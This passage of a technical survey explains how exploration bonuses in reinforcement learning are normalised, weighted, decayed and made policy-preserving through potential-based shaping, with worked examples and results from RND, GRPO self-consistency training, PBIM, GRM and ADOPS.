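The bonus weight and the entropy coefficient balance exploration against task reward, but their effect depends on how the learner processes the added term before updating its parameters. The learner may rescale a bonus, discount it, estimate its future value and divide the result by a standard deviation, so the same coefficient can have a strong effect in one system and a negligible effect in another.

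### From raw bonus to parameter update

In RND, the bonus and the task reward stay separate until just before the update. Burda and colleagues repeat these steps:

1. Run the policy for 128 steps in each parallel copy of the game, and store the task reward and the raw bonus at every step.
2. Update a running estimate of the bonus's scale, and divide the stored bonuses by it.
3. Calculate returns and advantages for the bonus with a discount factor of 0.99, carrying on past the end of each game.
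4. Calculate returns and advantages for the task reward with a discount factor of 0.999, stopping at the end of each game.
5. Add the two advantages, with a weight of 2 on the task reward and 1 on the bonus.
6. Update the policy with PPO, which also includes an entropy term with a coefficient of 0.001, and train the RND predictor.

If an action has a task advantage of 0.1 and a bonus advantage of −0.3, its combined advantage is 2 × 0.1 − 0.3 = −0.1. The update makes the action less likely, although it is better than average for the task.

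### When the scale of the bonus drifts

A raw prediction error has arbitrary units, so its size depends on the network and the environment. It also falls as the predictor trains. Suppose the average bonus starts at 1 and falls to 0.01 while the task reward stays the same. A bonus weight chosen for the start of training is then a hundred times too small later, and a weight chosen for the later stage lets the bonus overwhelm the task reward at the start.

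Burda and colleagues divide the bonus by a running estimate of the standard deviation of its returns. But if the bonus stream never ends, neither does its return, so the agent cannot observe a complete one. *Dealing with Sparse Rewards in Reinforcement Learning* (2019) describes a solution that uses past bonuses instead of future ones. The learner keeps a discounted sum

F_t = γF_{t−1} + b_t

and divides each bonus by the standard deviation of F. Multiplying every raw bonus by 10 also multiplies this standard deviation by 10, so the normalised bonus stays the same.

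However, normalisation can cancel the decline that was supposed to make the bonus harmless. If all bonuses fall to a tenth of their size and the running estimate follows them, the normalised bonuses return to their former size. They still distinguish more novel states from less novel ones, but their overall weight no longer fades. An estimate that averages over all of training adjusts more slowly and preserves more of the decline. *DEIR* (2023) keeps 90% of the old estimate at each batch, so after 22 batches the old value's weight is about 10%. *DEIR* also subtracts the moving average, which gives a negative bonus to any state less novel than the recent average.

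In *RLeXplore*, Yuan, Creus Castanyer and colleagues (2024) tested how details such as normalisation affect eight exploration bonuses, holding the PPO settings fixed. They used Super Mario Bros. without task reward and a grid task in which the agent must find a key and open a door. With almost all the bonuses, agents failed to explore unless the bonus was normalised in some way. In Mario, rescaling bonuses by their minimum and maximum was more reliable than the usual division by a running standard deviation.

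The inputs to the bonus network need normalisation too. RND's target network is never trained, so it cannot adapt to the scale of its inputs, and if that scale is unsuitable, its outputs may barely differ between observations. Burda and colleagues subtract a running mean from each input, divide by a running standard deviation and clip the result to between −5 and 5. When Yuan and colleagues only rescaled pixels to between 0 and 1, the RND agent scored zero in Mario.

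Scale also matters when one network estimates both the task return and the bonus return. *Scheduled Intrinsic Drive* (2019) points out that the larger return produces larger updates to the shared parameters, as though it had a higher learning rate. Its method adjusts the task reward instead of the bonus. A bonus of r at every step has a discounted return of r/(1 − γ), and the method sets the reward for success to three times that amount. With r = 0.01 and γ = 0.99, the bonus return is 1 and success earns 3. In the paper's experiments, this scaling worked better than dividing the bonus by a running standard deviation.

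### Separate discounts and episode boundaries

The task return should stop at the end of a game, but the bonus return need not. If the bonus return stops when the agent dies, an agent that fails a difficult jump towards an unseen room loses all the novelty it could have found later, so it becomes too cautious. Burda and colleagues argue that the only real setback from dying is the time needed to play back to the same place, so they let the bonus return continue into the next game. If the task return also continued, the agent could exploit it by collecting an easy reward near the start, dying on purpose and repeating.

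The two streams may also need different discount factors. Rewards in Montezuma's Revenge can be hundreds of steps apart. A reward 500 steps away keeps 61% of its value at γ = 0.999 but 0.7% at γ = 0.99.

A single value estimate cannot follow two discount factors or two rules about episode boundaries. However, the total return is the sum of the task return and the bonus return, so the learner can estimate them separately and add them:

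V(s) = V_task(s) + V_bonus(s)

In practice, one network usually has two outputs, called value heads, one for the task reward and one for the bonus. Burda and colleagues found that a single estimate of the combined return did slightly better than two when both reward streams were episodic, meaning that they ended with the game. They had expected two heads to help even in this case, because the task reward is stable while the bonus keeps changing.

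Their other ablations on Montezuma's Revenge gave mixed results:

- Without task reward, agents whose bonus return continued across games found more rooms and scored higher than agents whose bonus return stopped.
- With task reward, continuing the bonus return still led to more rooms, but the average score was similar.
- Raising the task discount factor from 0.99 to 0.999 greatly improved the score.
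- Raising the bonus discount factor to 0.999 as well made the score worse, although agents trained on the bonus alone had found more rooms with the higher value.

These comparisons are noisy. When Burda and colleagues reran their best setting with ten random seeds instead of five, they got very different results. They think this is probably because scores depend heavily on a few discrete choices, such as whether the agent goes left or right from the first room. Differences between versions of their code may also have contributed.

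Yuan and colleagues found a clearer benefit from two value heads. In a maze where an agent without a bonus never found the goal, agents with two heads did much better than agents that learned from the sum of the rewards. The benefit was smaller when the maze changed every episode. Some of those mazes put the goal near the start, so the agent without a bonus succeeded half the time.

### Decay schedules and leftover bonuses

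A designer can also reduce the bonus weight during training. Yuan and colleagues use geometric decay:

β_t = β₀(1 − κ)^t

With κ = 0.000001, the weight halves about every 693,000 steps. Morere and Ramos (2020), in *Intrinsic Exploration as Multi-Objective RL*, use 1/(1 + ct), which falls quickly at first and then slowly. With c = 0.1, the weight is 0.5 at t = 10, 0.09 at t = 100 and 0.01 at t = 1,000. In their small grid problems, very fast decay quickly led to returns near the maximum. Slower decay gave lower returns at first but later found better policies. The right schedule depends on how long the agent needs to explore, which the designer usually does not know in advance. Caron and colleagues show that information gain fades as the agent learns, so in theory it avoids this problem.

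A bonus can still affect the agent's value estimates after it has faded. Q-learning, a standard method for learning action values, moves its estimate only part of the way towards each new target. If the learning rate is 0.1 and nothing else changes, each update after the bonus stops leaves 90% of the excess value it added, so about 35% remains after ten updates. A table of values keeps the whole excess if the agent never tries the action again. The target also includes the estimated value of the next state, which may itself contain old bonuses.

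Morere and Ramos avoid this by learning task values Q and exploration values U separately. The agent chooses the action with the highest

Q(s,a) + κU(s,a)

where κ is now the exploration weight. Setting κ to zero removes the bonus from the agent's choices immediately. In a task where the agent walks along a cliff, they turned exploration off after 30 episodes. Agents with separate values kept performing well, while agents that had learned from the summed reward did much worse. This was a severe test, because learning stopped at the same time and the second group could not correct its values.

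In a taxi task, exploration was turned off once the agent had earned a return above 0.1 in five test episodes in a row. Agents with separate values reached this target after 111 episodes on average and then had an average return of 0.08. Agents with summed rewards took 242 episodes, and their average return then fell to −33.

Separate values do not remove all of the bonus's influence, because the bonus also affected which experiences the agent collected. A policy-gradient agent may also keep behaviour it learned from the bonus if dropping that behaviour would not change the task reward, since the update then does not push the policy away from it.

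### Three regimes of exploration strength

Normalisation can also affect whether an exploration term prevents collapse. *When Does Exploration Prevent Collapse?* (Hwang and Hwang, 2026) examines this in self-consistency training, which rewards a language model for agreeing with itself. In one version, test-time reinforcement learning (TTRL), the model samples a group of answers to a problem and is rewarded for each one that matches the most common answer. The method needs no correct answers to learn from, but it can make the model collapse to giving the same answer every time, even when that answer is wrong.

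Their basic model has one problem with n possible answers and a softmax policy. Answer i has probability p_i, which is also its reward, because this is the chance that another sample agrees with it. An exploration term with coefficient c pulls the policy towards giving every answer probability 1/n. It is equivalent to a penalty on the KL divergence from the uniform policy to the current one. Each logit then changes at the rate

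p_i(p_i − Σ p_j²) + c(1/n − p_i)

The first part strengthens answers that are already common, and the second strengthens answers with a probability below 1/n.

To find where these effects balance, suppose one answer has probability M and the others share the rest equally. Setting the rate of change to zero gives either the uniform policy or

c = n/(n − 1) · M(1 − M)

The right-hand side rises from 1/n at M = 1/n to a maximum of n/(4(n − 1)) at M = 1/2. Balanced policies with M above 1/2 are stable, while those with M below 1/2 are tipping points. The uniform policy is stable only if c is above 1/n. For ten answers, the two boundaries are therefore 0.1 and about 0.28:

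| Coefficient | Stable outcome | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.1 | One answer dominates | At c = 0.05, the leading answer ends at 95% |
| Between 0.1 and 0.28 | Depends on the starting policy | At c = 0.2, a leader that starts above 24% ends at 76%, and one that starts lower falls to 10% |
| Above 0.28 | All answers are equally likely | Every answer ends at 10% |

Early in training, a smaller exploration coefficient is enough to prevent collapse. If the leading answer has a probability of 20%, a coefficient above 0.18 stops it from taking over. Once it reaches 50%, the coefficient must be above 0.28. But this kind of smoothing prevents collapse only by removing all preference between answers. When one answer does take over, it is almost always the one that was most common at the start.

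The boundaries depend on the reward. With ten answers and groups of 16, they are 0.0875 and 0.243 if each sample's reward is the share of the other samples that agree with it, and 0.363 and 0.766 under TTRL's majority reward. Hwang and Hwang proved the formulas for the basic model, but calculated the majority-reward boundaries only for policies with one leading answer and equal probabilities for the rest.

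They also prove that, with exact gradients, changing the learning rate does not move the boundaries if the exploration term is part of the loss. Raising the sampling temperature changes how fast collapse happens but does not prevent it. GRPO divides only the reward part by its standard deviation, which makes the exploration term relatively weaker. For groups of 16, this raises the upper boundary by a factor of 6.55 for the agreement reward and 2.07 for the majority reward. KL penalties and entropy terms in GRPO's loss also become relatively weaker, because GRPO does not divide them.

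### A rare-answer bonus before or after GRPO's division

Another way to prevent collapse is to give each answer a bonus of −log(N/G), where N of the group's G samples give that answer. We can derive the required coefficient starting from a group near collapse, in which G − 1 samples agree and one differs. Each matching sample earns a reward of 1 and a bonus of log(G/(G − 1)), while the different one earns no reward but a bonus of log G.

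If the learner adds the bonus before GRPO's division, the different answer comes out ahead when

c log(G − 1) > 1

so the coefficient must be above 1/log(G − 1). Dividing the total by its standard deviation changes the size of the advantages but not which answer is ahead.

If the learner adds the bonus after the division, the bonus has to outweigh a larger reward gap. The rewards in this group have a standard deviation of √(G − 1)/G, which is 0.24 for 16 samples. Dividing by it widens the reward gap from 1 to 4.13 but leaves the bonus unchanged, so the required coefficient rises from 0.37 to 1.53.

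A policy that has not yet collapsed needs a smaller coefficient than this. Its groups contain more mixed rewards, so the standard deviation is larger and the division stretches the reward gap less. Hwang and Hwang calculated these thresholds:

| | G = 8 | G = 16 | G = 32 | G = 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bonus before the division | 0.51 | 0.37 | 0.29 | 0.24 |
| After, to prevent collapse with ten answers | 1.45 | 1.07 | 0.88 | 0.78 |
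| After, to prevent collapse with unlimited answers | 1.38 | 0.94 | 0.71 | 0.57 |
| After, to reverse collapse | 1.55 | 1.53 | 1.67 | 1.95 |

A bonus added after the division thus needs a coefficient about two to three times as large to prevent collapse, and up to eight times as large to reverse it. Hwang and Hwang tested the prevention thresholds on a small language model that answered ten-option questions with a single letter. They did two runs per setting, with groups of 8 to 64. Every run at 0.8 times the threshold collapsed, and none did at about 1.2 times.

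### The test on MATH-500

Hwang and Hwang then trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on 128 competition mathematics problems from MATH-500. They chose the problems so that the model's most common answer was initially wrong on about half of them. Each group had eight samples, and the predicted threshold for that size is 0.51 before the division and about 1.4 after it.

The table shows averages after 200 steps, over three to six runs per setting. A problem counts as collapsed if at least 95% of its answers agree. The percentage excludes problems that began near collapse or that the model often left unanswered. In the last column, a separate model that scores reasoning steps picks one of 32 answers.

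| Training | Collapsed | pass@1 | pass@32 | Best of 32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0% | 35.4% | 81.6% | 60.3% |
| No bonus | 72.5% | 48.1% | 56.1% | 52.6% |
| Bonus of 0.6 before the division | 0.6% | 36.5% | 71.0% | 56.9% |
| Bonus of 0.6 after the division | 71.7% | 48.7% | 57.2% | 52.8% |
| Bonus of 1.45 after the division | 13.0% | 40.4% | 70.8% | |

The bonus of 0.6 prevented collapse in all six runs when it was added before the division. Pass@32 was 15 percentage points higher than after training without a bonus, and pass@1 was 12 points lower. Pass@32 was still lower than before training, so the bonus preserved some of the model's existing variety but did not add to it.

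Collapse raises pass@1 by making the model give its most common answer more consistently. This removes occasional wrong answers where the most common answer is right, and occasional right answers elsewhere, but the second effect is smaller because those right answers were already in the minority. The bonus keeps both kinds of minority answer. In the basic model, no exploration term that applies equally to all answers can change which answer is most common, so correcting a wrong majority requires other information, such as a verifier.

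A bonus added after the division can also work if its coefficient is large enough, as the last row shows. Pass@32 was about as high as with the smaller bonus before the division, and pass@1 was somewhat higher. Too large a coefficient is harmful in either position. With 0.8 before the division or 1.8 after it, one run in three stopped producing answers in the required format.

### The case for adding novelty after normalisation

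Hu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *ExTra*, recommend the opposite placement. They train models on mathematics problems with a verifier and reward correct solutions for being different from earlier ones. The novelty b of a correct solution is 1 minus its highest similarity to other solutions to the same problem, measured on numerical summaries of their text. Incorrect solutions have b = 0. The advantage is

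A = (r − mean)/(standard deviation) + βb

where the mean and standard deviation come from the correctness rewards alone.

They object to adding novelty before normalisation because it changes the mean and standard deviation, and so distorts the correctness signal. The problem is greatest when every answer in a group is correct. Suppose five of six correct solutions have a novelty of 0.1 and the sixth has 0.4. If the learner adds novelty before normalisation, the sixth solution gets an advantage of 2.24 and the others get −0.45, whatever the value of β. The update then makes five correct solutions less likely, and would do so just as strongly if the differences in novelty were a hundred times smaller. If the learner adds novelty after normalisation, with β = 1, the advantages are 0.4 and 0.1.

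The two recommendations address different problems. In self-consistency training, a rare answer earns less reward than the common one, so the bonus must be large enough to reverse their order. Adding the bonus before the division fixes its weight relative to the reward. In *ExTra*, the bonus only has to distinguish between solutions that are already correct, so it doesn't have to exceed a gap in reward. Agreement on one final answer is also desirable there, as long as the model keeps several ways of reaching it. Groups with equal rewards are a main target of the novelty reward, and adding it before the division magnifies small differences within them. In TTRL, when all the answers in a group agree, their rewards and bonuses are equal, so neither placement has any effect.

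The coefficient in *ExTra* has a fixed meaning only in units of normalised advantage, so the bonus's weight relative to correctness changes with the number of correct answers. When three of six answers are correct, normalisation makes the gap between right and wrong 2, so a novelty of 1 counts half as much as correctness. When only one is correct, the gap is 2.68 and the same novelty counts 37% as much. Hwang and Hwang warn about this shift in relative weight, but it matters less when the bonus does not compete with correctness.

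Hu and colleagues support their placement of the novelty reward with algebra. Their ablations vary its coefficient, β, and the measure of novelty, but not the placement. Average pass@1 on six benchmarks rose from 48.0% with no novelty reward to 52.0% with β = 1, but fell to 41.6% with β = 5.

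## How a bonus changes the best policy, and bonuses that leave it unchanged

An exploration bonus that never fades can make the best policy one that earns no task reward. Suppose an agent can either finish, which earns 1 and ends the episode, or step into a side state and back again. Entering the side state always pays a bonus b, so an agent that keeps circling earns b on every second step. With γ = 0.99, its discounted return is

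b + γ²b + γ⁴b + … = b/(1 − γ²) = b/0.0199

Circling therefore beats finishing once b exceeds 0.0199, about a fiftieth of the task reward. The threshold is lower for an agent that discounts future rewards less, falling to 0.002 at γ = 0.999.

A fading bonus delays the agent instead of trapping it. Each lap postpones the final reward by two steps, which reduces its discounted value by 0.0199. If the Nth visit to the side state pays 0.1/√N, the best plan is to circle 25 times and then finish, because the 26th bonus would be smaller than that loss. If the count restarts in every episode, the agent wastes 25 laps each time.

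A bicycle-riding agent behaved in much the same way in a 1998 experiment by Randløv and Alstrøm. They rewarded it for riding towards a goal but did not punish it for riding away. The agent rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around its starting point, according to Klassen's lecture slides, *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (2016).

### Potential-based shaping

The bicycle agent could turn away from the goal and keep what it had earned by approaching it. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, close this loophole by giving every state a number Φ(s), its potential, and adding to the reward for each step

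F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Moving to a state with a higher potential earns a bonus, and moving back costs about as much.

To see why this leaves the best policy unchanged, write out the discounted sum of the added rewards:

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + …

The term γΦ(s₁) appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so it cancels, as does every later term except the last. After N steps, the sum is γᴺΦ(s_N) − Φ(s₀). If γᴺΦ(s_N) is zero or approaches zero, the total is −Φ(s₀), which the agent's actions can't change. Every policy's value changes by the same amount, so the ranking of policies stays the same. Klassen notes that near-optimal policies therefore stay near-optimal.

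In the loop, suppose the starting state has a potential of 0.2, the side state 0.5 and the end of the episode 0. Entering the side state earns 0.99 × 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.295, and returning earns 0.99 × 0.2 − 0.5 = −0.302. After discounting, one lap earns a total of −0.004 and circling forever earns −0.2. Finishing earns 1 − 0.2 = 0.8. Without the potentials, circling was worth 0 and finishing 1, so the potentials lower both values by 0.2, the potential of the starting state.

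In a task that never ends, the leftover term γᴺΦ(s_N) doesn't change the best policy if potentials are bounded, because discounting shrinks it to zero. If episodes end, the potential at the end must be zero. Suppose γ = 0.99 and the agent can take one exit that pays 1 and has a potential of 0, or another that pays 0.9 and has a potential of 0.2. Before subtracting the starting potential, the second exit is worth 0.9 + 0.99 × 0.2 = 1.098, so the agent takes it even though it pays less. Without discounting, the proof also requires every policy to reach an end state eventually.

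The factor γ in the formula must match the agent's discount factor. If the designer leaves it out and adds Φ(s′) − Φ(s), the penalty for returning to a state is worth slightly less than the earlier bonus for leaving it, because the penalty comes a step later. With potentials of 0 at the start and 2 in the side state, circling forever is then worth 0.02/0.0199 = 1.005, just above the value of finishing. Dividing the added rewards by a running standard deviation, as the previous section described for novelty bonuses, can also break the cancellation if the divisor changes between the bonus and the penalty.

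Ng and colleagues also proved that no other form of added reward has this guarantee unless the designer knows more about the environment. Any other fixed reward on states and actions changes the best policy in some task.

The ideal potential is the value of each state under the best policy. The shaped reward for a step then equals, on average, the action's advantage under that policy, which is zero for the best action and negative for the rest, so a learner that looked only one step ahead could act optimally. A designer who knew these values would not need to train an agent, but a rough estimate can help. In a grid where each step gave a reward of −1 and moves went in the intended direction at least 80% of the time, Ng and colleagues divided the distance to the goal by 0.8 and used the negative of the result as the potential. In a harder version, the agent had to pick up numbered flags in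 order, and the potential rose with each flag.

### When the potential depends on history

The 1999 theorem does not cover novelty bonuses because it assumes that each state has a fixed potential. Novelty bonuses depend on the agent's past experience, so the same step can earn different amounts at different times.

Forbes, Gupta and colleagues (2024), in *Potential-Based Reward Shaping For Intrinsic Motivation*, show how far the proof extends. Let Φ_t be a number attached to time step t, which can depend on anything that has happened so far. The sum still telescopes, because the learner adds γΦ_{t+1} at one step and subtracts the same Φ_{t+1} at the next. From step t to the end of an episode of N steps, the added rewards therefore come to

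γᴺ⁻ᵗΦ_N − Φ_t

The best policy stays the same if the expected value of this expression does not depend on the action at step t. Earlier work satisfied this condition by keeping Φ_t independent of that action and setting Φ_N to zero. A novelty bonus usually violates the condition, because the agent's route determines how much novelty it encounters.

In 2015, Harutyunyan and colleagues published a method for turning any reward on states and actions into a potential-based one. Behboudian and colleagues later proved that the method could change the best policy, because its guarantee held only for the first action of each episode. Their alternative, policy-invariant explicit shaping (PIES), reduces the weight of the added reward to zero before training ends.

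### Paying the bonus and taking it back

Potential-based intrinsic motivation (PBIM), the method of Forbes and colleagues, pays the bonus as usual until the last step of the episode and then takes it all back. If the bonus at step n was b_n, the last step's added reward is

−Σ b_n/γᴺ⁻¹⁻ⁿ

where the sum runs over all earlier steps. Dividing by a power of γ adds interest, so that the repayment cancels the bonuses exactly after discounting. If the agent in the loop makes one lap and then finishes, it earns b at once and 1 − b/γ² two steps later. The total is b + γ² − b = 0.9801. One lap is now simply a delay, and finishing immediately is better for any b.

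The method requires episodes that end, because an agent that circles forever never has its bonuses taken back. It also requires bonuses that do not depend on later actions. Count bonuses and RND meet this second requirement, but empowerment usually does not, because it measures what the agent could still do.

Because most bonuses are positive and the penalty that later cancels them is large, an agent may at first learn that states late in an episode are bad. These are often the states it should explore. A normalised version avoids this by first subtracting the average bonus, which keeps both the typical bonus and the typical cancelling term close to zero.

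*Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation*, a longer paper by Forbes, Villalobos-Arias and colleagues (2024), lets the designer choose when to collect the repayment. In generalised reward matching (GRM), the learner subtracts each bonus D steps after paying it, or at the end of the episode if that comes sooner:

b_t − b_{t−D}/γᴰ

If the delay D before repayment is 0, the bonus cancels immediately. If D is as long as the episode, GRM becomes PBIM. In its general form, which also lets the designer spread a repayment over several steps, GRM provably covers exactly the same rewards as potential-based shaping.

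They tested these methods in a small grid where the agent must fetch a key, open a door and reach a goal within 640 steps. The bonus was α divided by the number of visits to the current position in that episode. Waiting one step lowers the discounted task reward by at most 1 − γ, so an agent that has already been on a square n times gains by waiting there if α/(n + 1) is larger than 1 − γ. By this rule, it never gains by waiting when α = 0.005 and γ = 0.99. With γ = 0.995, it gains on squares with up to two previous visits when α = 0.02, and up to three when α = 0.025. The table gives the average number of steps per episode at the end of training. Values near 635 mean the agent almost never reached the goal.

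| Reward | α = 0.005, γ = 0.99 | α = 0.02, γ = 0.995 | α = 0.025, γ = 0.995 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No bonus | 35.9 | 634.8 | 634.8 |
| Plain bonus | 37.3 | 60.5 | 62.0 |
| PBIM | 37.1 | 635.9 | 634.7 |
| PBIM, normalised | 36.4 | 51.8 | 51.2 |
| GRM, D = 10 | 37.4 | 37.6 | 37.6 |
| GRM, D = 10, normalised | 36.8 | 37.1 | 38.0 |
| GRM, D = 1 | 36.2 | 634.5 | 35.7 |
| GRM, D = 1, normalised | 36.9 | 36.3 | 37.5 |

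With the higher discount factor, agents needed a bonus to find the goal, but with the plain bonus they took about 60 steps when 36 were enough. Most GRM variants removed nearly all of the extra steps. PBIM without normalisation failed, and GRM with D = 1 failed at one setting but found the shortest routes at a slightly different one. The guarantee covers every row except the first two, so knowing whether it holds is little help in predicting whether training will succeed.

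On a grid beside a cliff, tabular Q-learning agents with either a plain RND bonus or unnormalised PBIM never learned to reach the goal. An agent with normalised PBIM did as well as one with no bonus. On a longer cliff, where the task reward alone was too sparse, the agent with normalised PBIM earned more than the one with no bonus, but no agent settled on a stable policy.

### Bonuses that can depend on the action

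PBIM and GRM preserve the best policy by making the total bonus the same for every action. This is stricter than necessary, since an action can earn a larger bonus without changing the agent's choice if the difference is small enough. Forbes, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping*, use this slack in a method called ADOPS. It keeps separate value estimates for the task reward and the bonus. If an action is worse than the policy's average for the task, ADOPS lowers its bonus b, where necessary, until

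Q_task(s,a) + b + γV_bonus(s′) < V_task(s) + V_bonus(s)

If the action is at least as good as average for the task, ADOPS raises b, where necessary, until the left side is no smaller than the right.

An agent that finishes the loop task immediately has a task value of 1 and a bonus value of 0. Making one lap first lowers the task value to 0.9801, so circling becomes worthwhile when the bonus for the side state reaches 0.0199. ADOPS therefore leaves a bonus of 0.01 unchanged and cuts a bonus of 0.05 to just under 0.0199. The bonus can continue for as long as training does, and ADOPS works even if episodes never end.

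The guarantee is weaker if the agent already circles. With b = 0.05, circling has a task value of 0 and a bonus value of 2.51. Finishing has a task value of 1, so ADOPS adds a bonus of 1.51 to it. The two are then equal, and finishing becomes strictly better only once the agent has started to do it. The proof therefore assumes that training never settles on a policy when changing one action would bring such an improvement. It also assumes accurate value estimates, which a learner does not have early on. A variant called ADOPES starts with the plain bonus and gradually phases in the correction.

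### Shaping over what the agent knows

PBIM takes back every bonus at the end of an episode. This makes little sense if the bonus is meant to represent the value of information, because what the agent has learned is still useful in the next episode. Lidayan, Dennis and Russell (2024) make this objection in *BAMDP Shaping* and propose attaching the potential to the agent's knowledge.

A Bayes-adaptive Markov decision process (BAMDP) treats learning itself as a decision problem. The agent begins with a probability distribution over possible environments. A state in the BAMDP consists of the physical state s and the history h of everything the agent has observed. A policy is a complete learning algorithm, since it determines what the agent does after any history. The best policy explores exactly as much as is worthwhile given the agent's initial beliefs.

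The value of such a state splits into two parts:

V(s,h) = [V(s,h) − V(s,h₀)] + V(s,h₀)

Here h₀ is the initial history, before the agent has learned anything. The bracketed part, the value of information, is how much better the agent can do from s because of what it knows. The remainder, the value of opportunity, is what s was worth under the initial beliefs.

For example, suppose an agent has one choice left between a safe option that pays 0.5 and an unknown one that is equally likely to pay 1 or 0. The value of opportunity is 0.5. Having learned that the unknown option pays 1 is worth another 0.5, while having learned that it pays 0 is worth nothing, because the agent would have got 0.5 anyway. Watching static for hours makes the agent's history longer but adds no value of information.

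Lidayan and colleagues classify bonuses by whether they approximate the value of information or the value of opportunity. Counts, prediction error and information gain approximate the first, and a reward for being near a goal approximates the second. A bonus misleads the agent when the approximation is poor, as with prediction error in front of a noisy television. Rewarding predictable observations instead is useful where surprises are dangerous, but in a safe environment it can keep the agent looking at a blank wall.

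The shaping reward has the familiar form, with a potential φ that depends on the whole history:

F = γφ(h_t) − φ(h_{t−1})

Over the agent's whole life the sum telescopes to −φ(h₀), so the best learning algorithm stays the best. Lidayan and colleagues prove that only rewards of this form guarantee this in every problem, as in the 1999 theorem. The guarantee is weaker for an algorithm that plans only k steps ahead, because the last potential it considers does not cancel. Over those k steps it can lose up to 2γᵏ times the largest potential. At γ = 0.99, this factor is 0.73 for k = 100 and 0.013 for k = 500.

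They tested the theorem with meta-learning, in which an outer algorithm trains a network that must learn within each short lifetime. The network had ten pulls on two arms. One arm gave a reward with probability 0.9 and the other with probability 0.1, and which was which was random. Without a bonus, the outer algorithm first produced networks that switched arms too often. Using the number of pulls on whichever arm gave the first reward as a potential led it to a good strategy sooner, and the final strategy was still optimal. When the same number was used directly as a bonus, the network learned to keep pulling that arm even if it was the bad one, which happens 10% of the time if early pulls are random.

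### Potentials that only rise

Most reinforcement learning searches for a good policy within an episode rather than for a good learning algorithm. In this setting, a potential based on history can still change the best policy, because the potential at the end of the episode depends on what the agent learned during it, and nothing cancels it. Lidayan and colleagues prove that this distortion eventually becomes arbitrarily small if the potential has an upper limit and never falls. Such a potential can make only finitely many increases above any given size, so after some point in training all its increases are smaller than that.

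Their example has 100 levers, one of which pays 10, with γ = 0.9 and a potential equal to the number of different levers tried. After k levers, pulling a new one earns a bonus of 0.9(k + 1) − k and pulling an old one earns 0.9k − k, so the bonus for a new lever is always 0.9 higher. This advantage disappears once the agent has tried every lever, and it is too small to draw the agent away from the correct one. The agent tried more levers than an agent without a bonus and settled on the correct one. With a bonus for the entropy of its last ten pulls, the agent kept switching between the correct lever and others.

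After a potential stops rising at a value c, it still adds −(1 − γ)c to the reward at every step. This constant cannot affect the agent's choices when all episodes have the same length, but if the agent can end an episode early, it acts as a penalty for continuing. With c = 10 and γ = 0.99, the penalty is 0.1 per step. Subtracting the upper limit from the potential removes the penalty once the potential reaches that limit.

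Prediction error goes up and down, so it does not meet the condition. Lidayan and colleagues split it into two potentials. The first is a fixed model's error in the current state, which draws the agent towards unfamiliar places and works like an ordinary potential. The second is the learned model's best accuracy so far on a fixed set of transitions. The fixed model and the set of transitions can change between episodes but not within one. In front of the noisy television, the accuracy cannot keep rising. If the static gives the fixed model an error of 1, each further step of watching earns −0.01 at γ = 0.99.

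In Mountain Car, the car must first drive up the slope opposite the goal to gain momentum. The task reward is −1 per step, for up to 200 steps. Lidayan and colleagues trained PPO with three kinds of added reward, using ten random seeds for each:

- A bonus for distance from the bottom of the valley got the car higher early in training, but the agent then avoided the goal in order to keep collecting the bonus.
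- A potential equal to the current distance preserved the best policy but did not help the agent learn, perhaps because the car had to give back its reward each time it rolled downhill.
- A potential equal to a smoothed version of the greatest distance reached so far in training led the agent to the goal sooner, without the reward hacking.

The two potentials differ in whether the agent later loses the bonus it has received. The greatest distance reached never falls, so the agent loses almost no reward by rolling back to gain speed.

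### What the guarantees buy

A guarantee that a bonus leaves the best policy unchanged does not ensure that training finds that policy. Bahrpeyma (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, separates the question of whether a solution to the shaped problem also solves the original from the question of whether the shaped problem is easier. Researchers have proved answers to the first question under stated conditions, but they have much less theory for the second.

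Potential-based shaping does not change the exact policy gradient. It lowers Q(s,a) and V(s) by the same amount for every policy, so the advantage, Q − V, stays the same, and the exact gradient depends on the reward only through the advantage. An agent that follows exact gradients into the wall of a deceptive maze will still do so after shaping. The same holds for PBIM and GRM, because their total added reward does not depend on the action. Any benefit must come from how a real learner estimates values, for instance when its estimates begin at zero and a shaping reward gives it information sooner.

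Wiewiora (2003), in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, proves that in tabular Q-learning, adding a potential-based reward has the same effect as adding Φ(s) to the initial Q-values. Given the same experience, the two learners make identical updates, and under the usual rules for choosing actions they behave identically. A good potential therefore speeds up learning, but a bad one can slow it severely. If the initial values are too low, the agent may need time exponential in the number of states and actions to reach the goal even once. With optimistic initial values in a deterministic environment, the time is polynomial.

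Subtracting earlier bonuses can also remove the exploration the designer wanted. On the long chain from the first section, a bonus of 1 for each new state rewards every step forward. Under GRM with D = 1 and γ = 0.99, the agent still receives 1 for the first new state, but 1 − 1/0.99 ≈ −0.01 for each later one. A longer delay lets the agent pursue the bonus for a while before it learns about the subtraction, which is how Forbes and colleagues explain PBIM's benefit. In an easy task, the agent may learn about the subtraction too soon. In the key-and-door grid with α = 0.005, normalised PBIM took 1.67 million steps to converge, compared with 1.46 million for the plain bonus.

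The deduction that cancels a bonus also grows exponentially with the delay. At γ = 0.99, it is 1.1 times the bonus after 10 steps, 2.7 times after 100 and about 23,000 times after 1,000. Forbes and colleagues found that this made PBIM fail in Montezuma's Revenge, where episodes can be very long. They ran both versions once each with an RND bonus. The action probabilities became extreme almost immediately, and neither agent ever scored.

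GRM worked best there with a delay of one step, but over ten runs per version it still scored significantly below plain RND. PIES reduced the bonus to zero by the middle of training, which is when the guarantee began to apply. It did well at first, but its score fell sharply as the bonus approached zero and did not recover with further training on the task reward alone.

ADOPES, the version of ADOPS that phases in its correction, had the highest final score and was significantly better than RND (p = 0.038, 20 runs each). The evidence is modest because it comes from one game and Forbes and colleagues tested three versions of their method. An agent with half the usual bonus weight also learned faster, so the default weight was probably too high for this task.

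## Keeping exploration rewards out of the final policy

Potential-based methods change the bonus so that it no longer alters the best policy. Other methods leave the bonus as it is and limit its influence on the final policy. Limiting it is useful because a bonus that makes one task solvable can lower the score on another, and designers often cannot predict which will happen.

### One agent with different bonuses

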